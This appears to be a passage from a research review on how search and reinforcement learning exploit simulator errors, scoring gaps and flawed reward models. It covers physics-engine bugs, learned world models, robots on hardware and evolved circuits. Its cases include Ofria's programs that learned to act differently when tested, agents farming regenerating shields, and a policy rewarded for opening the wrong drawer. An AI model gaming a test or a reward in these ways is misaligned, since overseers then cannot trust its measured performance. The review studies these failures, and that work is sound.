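William Punch's search for new carbon molecules is the clearest case of one repair exposing another error. The physicists working with Punch hoped to find a molecule similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms, but the search first put every atom at the same point. Their model of the forces between atoms was well tested, but presumably only on plausible arrangements, and a search also tries implausible ones. When the patched model also produced impossible results, the physicists ended the collaboration, so we don't know whether a second repair would have been enough.

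Charles Ofria closed a loophole after several attempts. He was studying how self-copying programs evolve under high mutation rates. Programs that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to stop programs from improving in this way so that he could study how they become robust to harmful mutations. The system paused at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

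Replication rates stayed constant at first, then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it copied itself faster afterwards.

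Testing each mutant more often would have reduced this advantage without eliminating it. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability *p*, fails any test in which it does so, and later gains speed in proportion to *p*. With *k* independent tests, its expected gain is proportional to

*p* · (1 − *p*)ᵏ

which is largest at *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). A single test favours organisms that perform the task half the time, with an expected gain of 0.25. Ten tests favour those that perform it one time in 11, and the gain drops to about 0.035. Ofria's final repair was to track replication rates along each line of descent and delete any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

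The test correctly measured replication in the test environment, but Ofria cared about replication in the normal one. This was a scoring gap and involved no simulated physics.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar sequence in the game StarCraft II. Each unit in a small army had its own agent, and the reward counted damage to the enemies' health or shields. One alien race has shields that regenerate, so the agents spared these enemies, let their shields recover and damaged them again. According to the editors, the agents began leaving their battles to the game's built-in AI after the designers patched this exploit, although the order of events is doubtful.

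However, the researcher Jakob Foerster, whom they quote, places the second exploit in the first experiments without reward shaping (extra rewards for intermediate steps such as causing damage). Those agents would have received no reward for farming shields. The two exploits therefore probably arose under different versions of the reward, so they are weak evidence that patching one exploit leads to another.

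In other cases, a single repair was enough. The robots in NERO walked around walls after a bug fix, and Cheney's soft robots moved in lifelike ways after a patch to their simulator. Stories in which the first repair fails and a second exploit appears are more entertaining, so they are probably overrepresented in the published collections.

### Whether repairs run out of flaws

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that some flaw will always remain. Let *J*(*π*) be the expected long-run reward of a policy *π* in the real environment, and *J*′(*π*) its expected reward in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, *π*₁ and *π*₂, with

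*J*(*π*₁) > *J*(*π*₂) and *J*′(*π*₂) > *J*′(*π*₁)

Two policies form an exploitable pair when one is better in reality but the other scores higher in the simulator. The paper proves that such a pair exists in any sufficiently large, continuous set of policies, unless the simulator ranks all of them exactly as reality does, or either the simulator or reality gives them all the same score. Correcting most of a simulator's errors therefore usually leaves an exploitable pair.

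But the difference between the two policies may be tiny. If they really earn 10.001 and 10.000 points, and the simulator reverses their order by a similar margin, nobody will be surprised by the winner. The paper also defines a relaxed form of exploitability and derives a limit on how far ahead a planner can look and still be guaranteed to avoid it. So repairs can make the remaining errors too small to matter without removing them all. By the selection formula, smaller errors also account for less of the winner's lead.

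### A can that jumped out of its basket

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks in which simulated robots handle objects. In one episode, a robot controlled by the policy LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. They traced the jump to a single constant in the simulator's code.

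The auditing tool SimuGuard records every physics step and checks for sudden changes in an object's velocity. It selects objects that have touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, are moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. A selected object must then travel at least 4 centimetres, and either fly freely or keep colliding violently with its container.

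SimuGuard next discards motion that has an ordinary explanation. Gravity alone would give an object that has just fallen a height *z* a speed of √(2*gz*), so SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object is moving more than 1.5 times that fast. A similar rule covers objects the robot pushes indirectly, such as bread in a basket that it shoves across the floor. For the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 detected events physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult comparison clips. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were correct, so a person has to review them.

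The cause was in PhysX 5.3.1, this benchmark's physics engine. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX builds triangles from their corner points. It treated any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as if it had collapsed into a line. Thin basket walls consist of small pieces, so the calculation sometimes stopped early and returned a deep overlap for shapes that were not touching. In the 35 can episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the shapes were typically 15 millimetres apart.

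Across 99 such events, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes an overlap within one step, and moving a can that far in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. The measured change in velocity was 4.36 metres per second. With the much smaller threshold used in a later version of PhysX, the engine no longer reported any of 20 false contacts but still reported four real ones at the same depth. In new runs of five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes with the repaired engine and 89 of 100 with the original. The number of episodes with a jump fell from 12 to zero. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate barely changed.

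The can would not have flown out if PhysX had removed the false overlap gently. To study the removal separately, Zhou and colleagues left out the robot and placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly always overlapping it. PhysX threw the can from 91% of the positions, and MuJoCo at its default setting from 5%. These overlaps were real, so the comparison doesn't show how often either engine reports a false one. The results also depend on the settings. MuJoCo threw the can from 42% of the positions with stiffer contacts, and PhysX threw it from none when the researchers limited the separation speed to 0.1 metres per second.

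In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and PhysX shot the light cube out at 63 metres per second, more than four times the speed free fall could produce. The smaller threshold made no difference, because this overlap was real. The repair had removed the false contacts, but a search could still exploit the violent response to real ones.

### What an exact replay can establish

In most anecdotes, a team changes something and runs the search again. The second search uses different random numbers as well as the repair, and the team may have changed several things at once. If a strategy then disappears, that is weak evidence of what caused the strategy.

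SimuGuard avoids this problem by replaying a single episode. It rebuilds the scene from the original random seed and applies the recorded motor commands, which reproduces the episode bit for bit. It can then change one parameter a tenth of a second before the jump, leaving everything earlier identical. When Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which PhysX separates objects to 1 metre per second, 18 of the 21 can-task failures that involved a jump became successes.

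The timing of the change matters because a small early change can alter how the robot grips the can, and so change the outcome for reasons unrelated to the suspected error. Applying the same limit from the first step also turned both failures without a jump into successes. As a control, applying the limit briefly in 133 episodes without a jump changed no outcomes.

Replays also keep us from blaming the simulator for too many failures. LingBot-VA failed in 44 of 260 episodes on the five container tasks, and 40 of these failures contained a jump. Only 21 of the 40 became successes when the researchers slowed the separation of the affected object. Blaming the simulator for all 40 would nearly double the number the replays support. The true number could still be higher than 21, since a replayed robot repeats its recorded movements and can't react to the object's new position.

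### How an error becomes a strategy

The false contacts sometimes helped. Nineteen of the 59 episodes with a jump succeeded, mostly in the can task, where a can that flies out may land back in the basket. Ten of those 19 failed when replayed with slower separation, but total successes rose to 30. The error therefore hurt this policy, which had not learned to use it, more often than it helped.

The same error affected the benchmark's scripted demonstrations. A fixed program generates them using the exact positions of the objects, so they can't contain learned exploits. In 60 attempts at the can task, 18 demonstrations contained a jump with the original engine and one with the repaired engine.

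Sims's swimmers benefited from their simulator's error because faster twitching brought more offspring. Without such selection, an error mostly adds noise to the score. A search that rewarded only the can's final position might start from the lucky throws and gradually find release angles that return the can to the basket every time. This would work only if the jump were repeatable enough for small improvements to accumulate.

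The number of errors in a simulator is therefore a poor guide to how many surprising strategies it will produce. Even a simulator that works well for ordinary policies may contain an error that a long search would find, as happened with Punch's energy model.

### Moving policies between physics engines

Replacing the whole engine is a cruder test than repairing one error, because it changes many things at once. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids to imitate 14 recorded motions in one engine, then ran the finished policies in others. An attempt counted as a failure if the body's average position error exceeded half a metre at any point.

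| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Policies trained in all three engines at once succeeded 56% of the time in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. The team had matched friction, gravity, motors and time steps as closely as the engines allowed.

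These policies imitated ordinary human motions, so their failures are not evidence that they exploited an error. They had adapted to the details of one engine. A transfer test therefore needs an ordinary policy for the same task as a control, just as a repair test does.

An older experiment shows that a single transfer test can mislead. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained policies to balance a pendulum, with 100 training runs for each combination of engine and learning algorithm. The maximum score was 200. With TD3, policies trained in the Bullet engine averaged 182 there and 2.4 in MuJoCo, while those trained in MuJoCo averaged 199 there and 112 in Bullet. With DDPG, policies trained in MuJoCo averaged only 17 there but 105 in Bullet. Because these policies scored higher after the transfer,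 the drop in score can't be used to measure how much a policy depends on errors in the engine it was trained in. The two versions of the task were also written separately and may have differed in more than the engine.

Some policies show no noticeable loss in performance when moved to another simulator. In *∇Mimic* (2026), the scores of fully trained humanoid policies changed by at most 0.001 when they were moved from NablaEngine to MuJoCo Warp. Both engines used the same robot model and number of solver iterations. By contrast, enabling collisions between the robot's own body parts lowered the score of a policy trained by another method from 0.87 to 0.75. *UniLab* (2026) also found small differences when policies were moved in either direction between the engines MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim. Some of the large losses in the other experiments may therefore come from differences in the robot models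 or settings.

None of these experiments tested a surprising strategy in a second engine. They show what a control group would look like, but the prediction that strategies based on simulator errors lose most of their lead there remains untested.

### Policies trained inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator is trained on recordings to predict what happens next, so it has no equations of motion to repair, and its errors depend on what the recordings contain. Dharna and colleagues recount how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game Doom and then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found a way to move that kept monsters from shooting and made fireballs disappear after they had begun to form. The agent also had access to the network's internal state, which gave it more to exploit than what a player sees on the screen.

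*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a similar failure in more detail. Singh rebuilt a published network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from its last 32 states and joint commands. Singh trained it on the recording that the original developers had released, which contains 200 seconds of simulated trotting and no falls. Policies trained in three of these rebuilt simulators scored between 3.8 and 5.1 in them, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the developers' own network. At most 0.2% of 512 predicted episodes ended in a fall. When Singh tested the three policies in physics, they fell in all 80 episodes.

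"Physics" here means a MuJoCo model that Singh built by hand, not a real robot. The recording came from a different simulator, Isaac Lab, so the change of engine could have caused some of the falls. Two checks suggest this isn't the main cause. The developers' finished policy fell in only one of 80 episodes in the same MuJoCo model, and the policy trained in their network fell in 10% of its episodes.

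Singh's explanation is that the recording contained no falls for the rebuilt simulators to learn from. The failed policies had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the developers' policy did. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the developers' network also failed to predict any of the eight falls Singh tested it on, yet policies trained in it could walk.

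A repair test would add falls to the training data and change nothing else. Singh came closest, with 6 million new data points from the MuJoCo model that included random motion and runs by unsuccessful policies. The policy trained in the resulting simulator still didn't walk. Its reward included a penalty whenever the network's five sets of predictions disagreed, and because this penalty outweighed any reward for walking, the policy learned to end the predicted episode immediately. The average length fell from 228 steps to one. This failure came largely from a gap in the scoring, whereas the earlier one came from an error in the simulator. The result fits the difference version of the claim, but the comparison isn't clean because, as Singh acknowledges, the new simulators scaled the robot's measurements badly and had trained for only about a tenth of one pass through the data.

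Greater accuracy did not reliably help either. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' network and trained them a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced policies that could walk. Singh measured this accuracy on recordings of a good policy, but a policy in training also visits states that a good one never reaches.

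### Adding the missing failures

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested more directly whether training on examples of failure corrects a learned simulator. They started from successful recordings of a robot arm and altered the movements, for example by making the arm release an object too early or overshoot it. They ran the altered movements in a physics engine to see which failed. They then trained an existing model further on these failures, the altered movements that still succeeded, and the original data. A comparison model received the same number of training steps on the original data alone.

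On 484 failures that neither model had trained on, the comparison model predicted success about 80% of the time. The models trained on failures did so 30% to 43% of the time across four training runs. The comparison model had trained for equally long, so extra training alone can't explain the improvement. Xu and colleagues found that the kind of failure also mattered. With altered recordings, a model rated successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones, but the gap was only 0.014 with the same number of failures from the policy's own attempts. An altered recording shares its beginning with a successful one, which probably makes it easier for the model to learn which change caused the failure.

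A model can also appear less optimistic simply by predicting failure more often. One repaired model wrongly rated 38% of successful movements as failures, up from 31%. On a harder set of tasks, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures.

The robot itself performed no better. Its success rate, averaged over four sets of tasks, was 96.6% after training on failures and 96.8% after the comparison training. The altered movements were also fixed in advance, whereas a policy trained inside the repaired model could keep searching for actions that the model still wrongly rates as successful.

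## Real robots and real circuits

Testing a strategy in a second simulator can show that it depended on the first, but not what it would do on a real machine. Most robotics teams search in simulation and then run the finished policy on hardware, which reveals the strategies that still work there. A few researchers have instead run every trial of the search on hardware. Because these searches have no simulator to exploit, they test more directly whether surprises become rarer or merely different.

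### The reality gap

Controllers usually perform worse on a real machine than in the simulation that produced them, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey studied whether noise in the simulation could narrow it. If the simulated sensors and motors vary at random, a controller that needs one exact reading or a perfectly timed push will fail in many trials, and selection will favour controllers that tolerate small errors.

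Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux later made transfer one of the goals of the search. They ran a few controllers on the real robot, measured how much each one's behaviour differed from the simulation, and used these measurements to estimate the difference for the rest. Evolution then favoured controllers that scored well and were likely to transfer.

A third treatment, which spread in the late 2010s, randomises the simulated physics. Masses, friction and delays change from one trial to the next, so a policy has to work across a range of values. This helps with errors that averaging can't remove because they would otherwise be the same in every trial, but not with physics that every version of the simulator leaves out.

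What a simulator leaves out can matter more than how detailed it is overall. In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) tried to get a Baxter robot to turn a tool in its gripper to a chosen angle by swinging its arm and loosening or tightening its grip. Policies trained in V-REP, a detailed general-purpose simulator, failed completely on the robot, swinging the tool in random directions and dropping it. Antonova and Cruciani blame V-REP's oversimplified model of how the robot carries out commands. They wrote a much simpler simulator that included noisy friction and random delays in the arm and fingers. Policies trained in it succeeded on the robot in about 93% of trials with the tool they had modelled and 83% with a tool of another material.

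The reward used in training can affect a robot's real-world performance as much as the simulated physics. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) compares policies for the Go1, a four-legged robot, trained on rewards written by a language model. With a reward from a system called Eureka, which used neither randomised physics nor a safety instruction, the real robot didn't walk. With a reward from its successor, DrEureka, it walked at 1.21 metres per second without any randomisation. With randomised physics, DrEureka's best policy reached 1.83 metres per second, against 1.32 for a human-designed one. In this comparison, the new reward added more speed than the randomisation did.

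A policy can fail on hardware without having exploited a simulator error, just as ordinary walking policies often fail when researchers move them to another physics engine. To attribute the failure to an exploit, we need to know what the policy did in the simulator and why it worked there.

### A fish that fluttered

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, provide such an explanation for a soft robotic fish with a single motor. They trained its policy in MuJoCo with a fluid model that has no memory. The model calculates the force on the tail from the tail's velocity at that instant, and ignores the wake that earlier strokes have left in the water. If the tail swings with amplitude *A* at frequency *f*, then

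*v* = *A* · 2π*f*

thrust ∝ *v*²

A swing of 20 degrees once a second and one of 2 degrees ten times a second reach the same velocity, so the model predicts the same thrust for both. A real fish gets its thrust from vortices that build up over a large stroke.

When the policy could command the motor angle directly, training converged on the small, fast flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy reached the same speed with a smaller amplitude and a higher frequency. Smoothing the commands with a filter also raised the frequency. In a later comparison, a filtered policy had 93% of its tail-velocity power below 4 hertz when swimming forward but only 68% when reversing.

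To address this, the team restricted the policy's commands. It had measured the fluid forces at tail frequencies of 1 to 4 hertz, so it added a program that generates a smooth, rhythmic stroke and limits its frequency. The policy sets the stroke's amplitude and turning, and its frequency up to that limit. In simulation, this kept 97% of the velocity power below 4 hertz, compared with 44% for the policy that commanded the motor directly.

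The restricted policy then controlled the fish in an outdoor pool without further training. The fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 fixed targets, and of 5 of 8 when someone disturbed the fish or the water. It reached targets almost directly behind it, although training had included none there. Its tail beat about 1.3 times a second. The transfer worked even though the team had mistakenly set the frequency ceiling to 6 hertz and had trained the policy with a nearly ideal motor that differed greatly from the real one.

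The flutter exploited an omission in the model. The engine solved the equations it was given, but these left out the wake, and a shorter time step would not have restored it. It is less certain that the flutter would have failed in water. The motor did not reproduce the rapid oscillation that the unrestricted policy commanded, but Maloney and colleagues never ran that policy on the real fish, and they say that only a controlled comparison of both policies would settle this.

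The remedy also made the flutter unavailable without correcting the simulator's fluid model. If some fast, small stroke that nobody had thought of worked well in real water, this policy could not have found it.

### Jittering feet and the wrong drawer

A second case comes from *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small four-legged robot and a MuJoCo simulation of it. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards in the simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet to slide the body forward, much like the twitching and vibrating creatures that earlier simulators produced. The real robot could not reproduce this movement.

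The team adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until rapid motor commands no longer made the body slide, and also slowed the simulated motors' response. It then trained 2,304 new policies and ran a sample of them, ranging from fast to slow, on the robot. Every policy in the sample walked in the right direction. Because the team made both changes at once, we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

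The policies ranked differently on the robot than in simulation, and the fastest in simulation came only sixth. We would expect this if part of a winner's lead in simulation comes from simulator error, although differences between individual robots or runs could have the same effect.

The jitter supports the reduction version of the claim, because the exploit disappeared on a real machine. A scoring gap behaves differently. Some teams now train robots using a neural network that estimates from camera images whether the robot has done its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one such network, Robometer, to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer also gave high scores to runs in which the arm opened the upper drawer.

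Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(score/*β*), where *β* sets how far the policy may move from its starting point, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Say the arm starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, and the scores are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With *β* = 0.5, the shares become 34%, 25% and 41%. Successes score highest, but wrong drawers also become more common, because both replace failures that score much lower. A team that only watched the success rate would think training was going well.

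Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, scoring corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

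For the last row, the team re-rendered the images with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position, so that opening the upper drawer earned no reward. This is close to a proper repair test because the task and the training method stayed the same, but the team ran the corrected policies after the others instead of alternating them. The 95% interval for the difference between Robometer and the completion signal is wide, from about 4 to 25 percentage points, but excludes zero.

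Any arm that can open the right drawer can also open the wrong one, so there was no reason for the habit to disappear on hardware. Luo and colleagues were looking for this failure, so it probably didn't surprise them much. Still, the jittering of the feet did disappear on hardware, and the difference version predicts this contrast.

Unexpected behaviour can also come from the training data. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a real robot whose policy was trained in a learned simulator. The robot developed its own way of searching for a cube it couldn't see. It backed up blindly, and if the cube was behind it, it dragged the cube further away. The paper attributes this to poor searching in the recorded demonstrations.

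### Elbow walking and the forced gripper

Two of the best-known robot surprises come from simulation, though they are easily mistaken for hardware results, and their strategies seem physically sound. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), a six-legged robot learns to walk again after damage. Before the robot goes into service, an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites builds a map of gaits in simulation. It sorts gaits by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, in five levels from never to always, and keeps the fastest gait for each combination. Six feet and five levels give 15,625 combinations, and the map contains gaits for about 13,000 of them.

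One combination requires that no foot touches the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this was impossible until the algorithm found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The test ignored the first few tenths of a second, so foot contact before the flip didn't count.

The account of the elbow walk describes a simulated robot. The real robot ran other gaits from such maps well. When undamaged, it reached a median speed of 0.32 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for a standard hand-designed gait. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for ordinary walking, which makes a physical elbow walk plausible. But a robot lying on its back scrapes its joints along the floor, and the simulator may predict this badly even if it predicts foot contact well.

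In the other case, the arm forced open its disabled gripper by hitting a small box with a fast sweep across the table. Before disabling the gripper, Ecarlat and colleagues had used MAP-Elites to find many ways for the arm to move the box, including grasping it and launching it into a basket. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether this arm was real or simulated.

The answer matters more here than for the elbow walk, because a box hitting closed fingers at speed is the sort of collision in which simulated bodies can overlap. The overlap might push the fingers apart more easily than a real box would. A real gripper might also give way, because gears and joints have some play. The motion looks reasonable, but without a hardware run or a repair test, we can't say whether it depended on a simulator error.

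### Circuits evolved on the chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment that used no simulator. The candidates were configurations of an FPGA, a chip whose cells and connections a user can rewire with software. The program loaded each candidate onto a real chip and measured how well the circuit worked.

According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, the task was to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, and the finished circuit output zero volts for one and five for the other. After 220 generations the chip did little more than copy its input to its output, and by generation 1,400 it identified more than half of the tones. Damn Interesting reports that the best circuit appeared after just over 4,000 generations, while Lehman and colleagues report 5,000.

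Thompson had hoped for a working circuit, but how it worked surprised him. Many of the cells in its ten-by-ten array seemed to play no part. Thompson expected that disabling the ones not connected to the main circuit would have no effect, but it made the performance worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between the cells. The circuit also relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip, and worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory.

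A simulator that treats each cell as a 0 or a 1, and lets cells influence each other only through wires, would have given the disconnected cells no effect, so a search in that simulator could not have found this circuit. A search on a real chip has no simulator errors to exploit, but engineers also use a simplified model when they think about chips. The circuit was surprising because it relied on physics that this model leaves out.

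The circuit does share one weakness with strategies that exploit a simulator, in that it depended on the conditions in which it evolved. Moving the circuit to a second chip or a cold room would test for this dependence, as running a simulated strategy in a second physics engine would. If Thompson had wanted a circuit for mass production, we could call the result a scoring gap, since the score measured performance on only one chip at one temperature. Scoring every candidate on several chips at several temperatures would close that gap.

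Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a different goal for their hardware, which was to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. According to Dharna and colleagues, the two researchers used a board of switches to which they could attach transistors, and deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's frequency. The score rewarded any output, then a frequency of 25 kilohertz, and then steadiness.

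One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output was an unstable wave whose frequency changed rapidly. Evolution had produced a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

The strategy worked because the room was full of signals and the scoring method gave credit for them. Each measurement lasted only 2 milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles at 25 kilohertz, and the outside signals were often stable for that long. A longer measurement or metal shielding around the board should have revealed that the circuit relied on them. A simulation of the same components would probably have left out the neighbouring computers, so this way of cheating would have been available only in hardware and the search would have had to find something else.

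These two experiments are strong evidence that physical search can surprise its designers, but poor evidence of how often it does. Thompson wanted evolution to go beyond conventional design methods, and Bird and Layzell wanted to know whether it would exploit hardware properties that nobody had modelled, so they restricted the search far less than an engineer building a reliable circuit would.

### Robots that spun, reversed and hid food

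Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici worked with simple physical robots that had to drive towards a lamp. Each had two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described a textbook solution, in which the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left wheel, so the robot turns towards the brighter side. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strength of the connections to see whether it would find this solution.

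Lehman and colleagues report that the robots reached the light, though often in unexpected ways. Some drove towards it backwards. Others spun in loops whose curvature changed with the light, so the loops drifted towards the lamp.

Watson and Ficici analysed the spinning and found that a very large share of the possible connection strengths produces it, whereas Braitenberg's solution requires a delicate balance that only a tiny share provides. Spinning also still worked at high motor speeds, at which the textbook robot couldn't correct its course in time. It coped better with small differences between robots and was less likely to get stuck in a corner.

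This is a valid surprise, and it fits the explanation that surprises come from the range of strategies a search can reach. It also shows that the range does not have to be enormous. Two sensors and two wheels allow only four direct connections, yet people who knew the standard answer had overlooked a better one. Differences between the real robots helped make spinning attractive, and a simulation with identical robots and perfect motors might have hidden this advantage.

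Sara Mitri and colleagues studied how communication evolves in groups of small wheeled robots. A robot scored by finding food and avoiding poison. Both were large red lights, which the robots could tell apart only at close range. Each robot could switch on a blue light. When conditions favoured cooperation, robots evolved to switch on their blue lights at the food, which guided the others to it.

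Competition produced stranger results. Once some robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to shine blue at the poison. In other runs, the team expected competing robots to keep their lights off, but some lit up at the food and drove behind it, where the others couldn't see the light.

Both tricks need only a lamp, a line of sight and something to hide behind, so neither requires a simulator error. The rules permitted them, but the designers had not foreseen them. However, Mitri and colleagues used both simulated and real robots, and Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the hiding appeared in simulation or on real robots. So we can be confident that the behaviour is physically possible, but less confident that it arose in a search on hardware.

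### When the measurement is wrong

Even where the physics is real, the score depends on a sensor or a person. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people trained a robot by comparing short video clips and choosing the one that came closer to the goal. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it appeared on screen to be holding it. The experimenters fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

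Dharna and colleagues don't state whether this robot was simulated. It probably was, since the judges watched a screen and the team could add cues to the scene. The exploit would work either way, because a real gripper can also block a real camera. The gap was in the scoring, since the judges rewarded the appearance of a grasp. Adding a second camera at another angle would have been a simple way to test a repair.

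Cully's six-legged robot came close to an error of this kind on real hardware. It measured its speed with a depth camera on its back. When a damaged robot flipped over, the software could record a movement of several metres forward or backward. Even the fastest gaits covered less than 2 metres in a five-second test, so a false reading of several metres would have ranked falling over above every real gait.

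Cully and colleagues prevented this by setting every reading below zero or above 2 metres to zero. They had anticipated the problem or noticed it in time, so it did not produce an anecdote. The rule also has a side effect. If the real robot had tried to walk on its elbows, it would have been upside down, and its camera readings might have caused the attempt to count as a failure.

A faulty sensor is the physical counterpart of a simulator error, because both give the search a different number from the one the designers meant to compute. Moving to hardware removes integrators and collision code but adds cameras, tracking software and voltmeters, which have their own rare, large errors. Search will favour those errors for the same reason it favours glitches in a physics engine.

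### How much searching a robot can do

On the whole, published surprises from physical robots are fewer and milder than those from simulation. This could be because reality offers less to exploit, as in the reduction version, or because researchers have done far less searching on physical robots.

Researchers can test far more candidates in simulation than on a real robot. Cully and colleagues simulated 40 million gaits for each map, which took two weeks on one computer. A test on the real robot took about eight seconds, so 40 million tests would have taken ten years without a break. The robot stopped after at most 20. Twenty random tests would have only a 0.2% chance of finding an exploit that one candidate in 10,000 triggers. The robot chose its tests from gaits that had already done well in simulation, rather than at random.

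The Open Ant allows a comparison between a real robot and a simulated one with nearly the same body. Lupu and colleagues let the real robot learn from scratch in trials of 80 minutes, five for each combination of learning algorithm and robot they tested. Its only reward was progress in the required direction, measured with an overhead camera. With one algorithm, each trial gave the robot about 40,000 steps. In the simulation, each of the 2,304 policies had 400,000 steps. At the real robot's rate, running them all would have taken one robot about three and a half years.

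The real robots learned to walk within about an hour. The team describes the resulting gaits as plausible and reports no counterpart to the jittering feet. It argues that learning on hardware avoids such exploits because the robot trains under the true dynamics. The argument is right for this exploit, but the hardware runs were too short to rule out others.

The designers had also narrowed the search to protect the machine. In the runs with 40,000 steps, each knee could move only 20 degrees and each hip 45. With the other algorithm, the robot could only combine eight movements that the team had designed after watching animals and other four-legged robots, so it was unlikely to do anything bizarre.

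Wear is one reason for such limits. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet until the team gave it rubbery socks, one leg broke during an experiment, and its legs sometimes got tangled in its cables. Cully and colleagues compared versions of their algorithm only in simulation, because testing them on the robot would have taken months and repeatedly worn it out or broken it. They also built a robotic arm, and when a comparison needed random movements, they first simulated each one and rejected any in which the arm hit itself. Precautions like this remove some of the oddest candidates before they reach the hardware.

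Danger also limits search on real robots, because nobody runs an unsafe policy for another thousand trials to see what strategies emerge. Before DrEureka randomises the physics, it uses its initial policy to find the range of physical values under which that policy still works. Without this step, 15 of 16 settings led to policies that were jerky or unsafe on the real robot.

Wear can also cause surprises. As the Open Ant walked, its feet ground fine dust from the wooden floor. The dust changed the friction, so the best gait could change during a single experiment. Lupu and colleagues point out that designers often can't foresee such effects and that simulators capture them poorly.

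Circuits suffer much less from these limits. A chip doesn't fall over, and reconfiguring it does little harm, so Thompson could run thousands of generations without supervision. The strangest results from physical search came from electronics, perhaps because trials there are safe and easy to repeat. Evolution also had unusual freedom in those experiments, so the comparison with robots is only suggestive.

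Researchers could test this explanation in simulation by restricting a search to the number of trials, joint limits and safety checks of a search on a real robot, then counting the surprises that remained. If a faulty simulator also produced few surprises under those conditions, the small number reported from real robots would be little evidence about whether reality is harder to exploit.

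## Games, virtual machines and software agents

The deflationary claim covers robust software as well as the physical world, but "robust" can mean several things. A program may apply its rules exactly even though the test that scores the results is wrong, or an agent can reach files that nobody meant it to touch. Exact rules remove simulator errors. If the program doesn't imitate anything outside itself, they also remove modelling omissions, since there is nothing to leave out. Permitted moves, scoring gaps and valid surprises remain possible.

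### Programs that are their own world

In 1990 Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which programs copy themselves in the memory of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Tierra deletes the oldest programs and those that cause the most errors. Copying is unreliable by design, so offspring contain mutations. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but Lehman and colleagues report that complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

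The ecologies that evolved in Tierra included parasites. A Tierra program finds its own subroutines with templates, short patterns in the code that mark where to jump. The machine also accepted matching templates in other programs. Some programs evolved that had no copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. If copying takes one step per instruction, a parasite half as long as its host can produce two offspring in the time the host needs for one. Hosts escaped by evolving templates that no longer matched, and parasites evolved new matches. Hyper-parasites then captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

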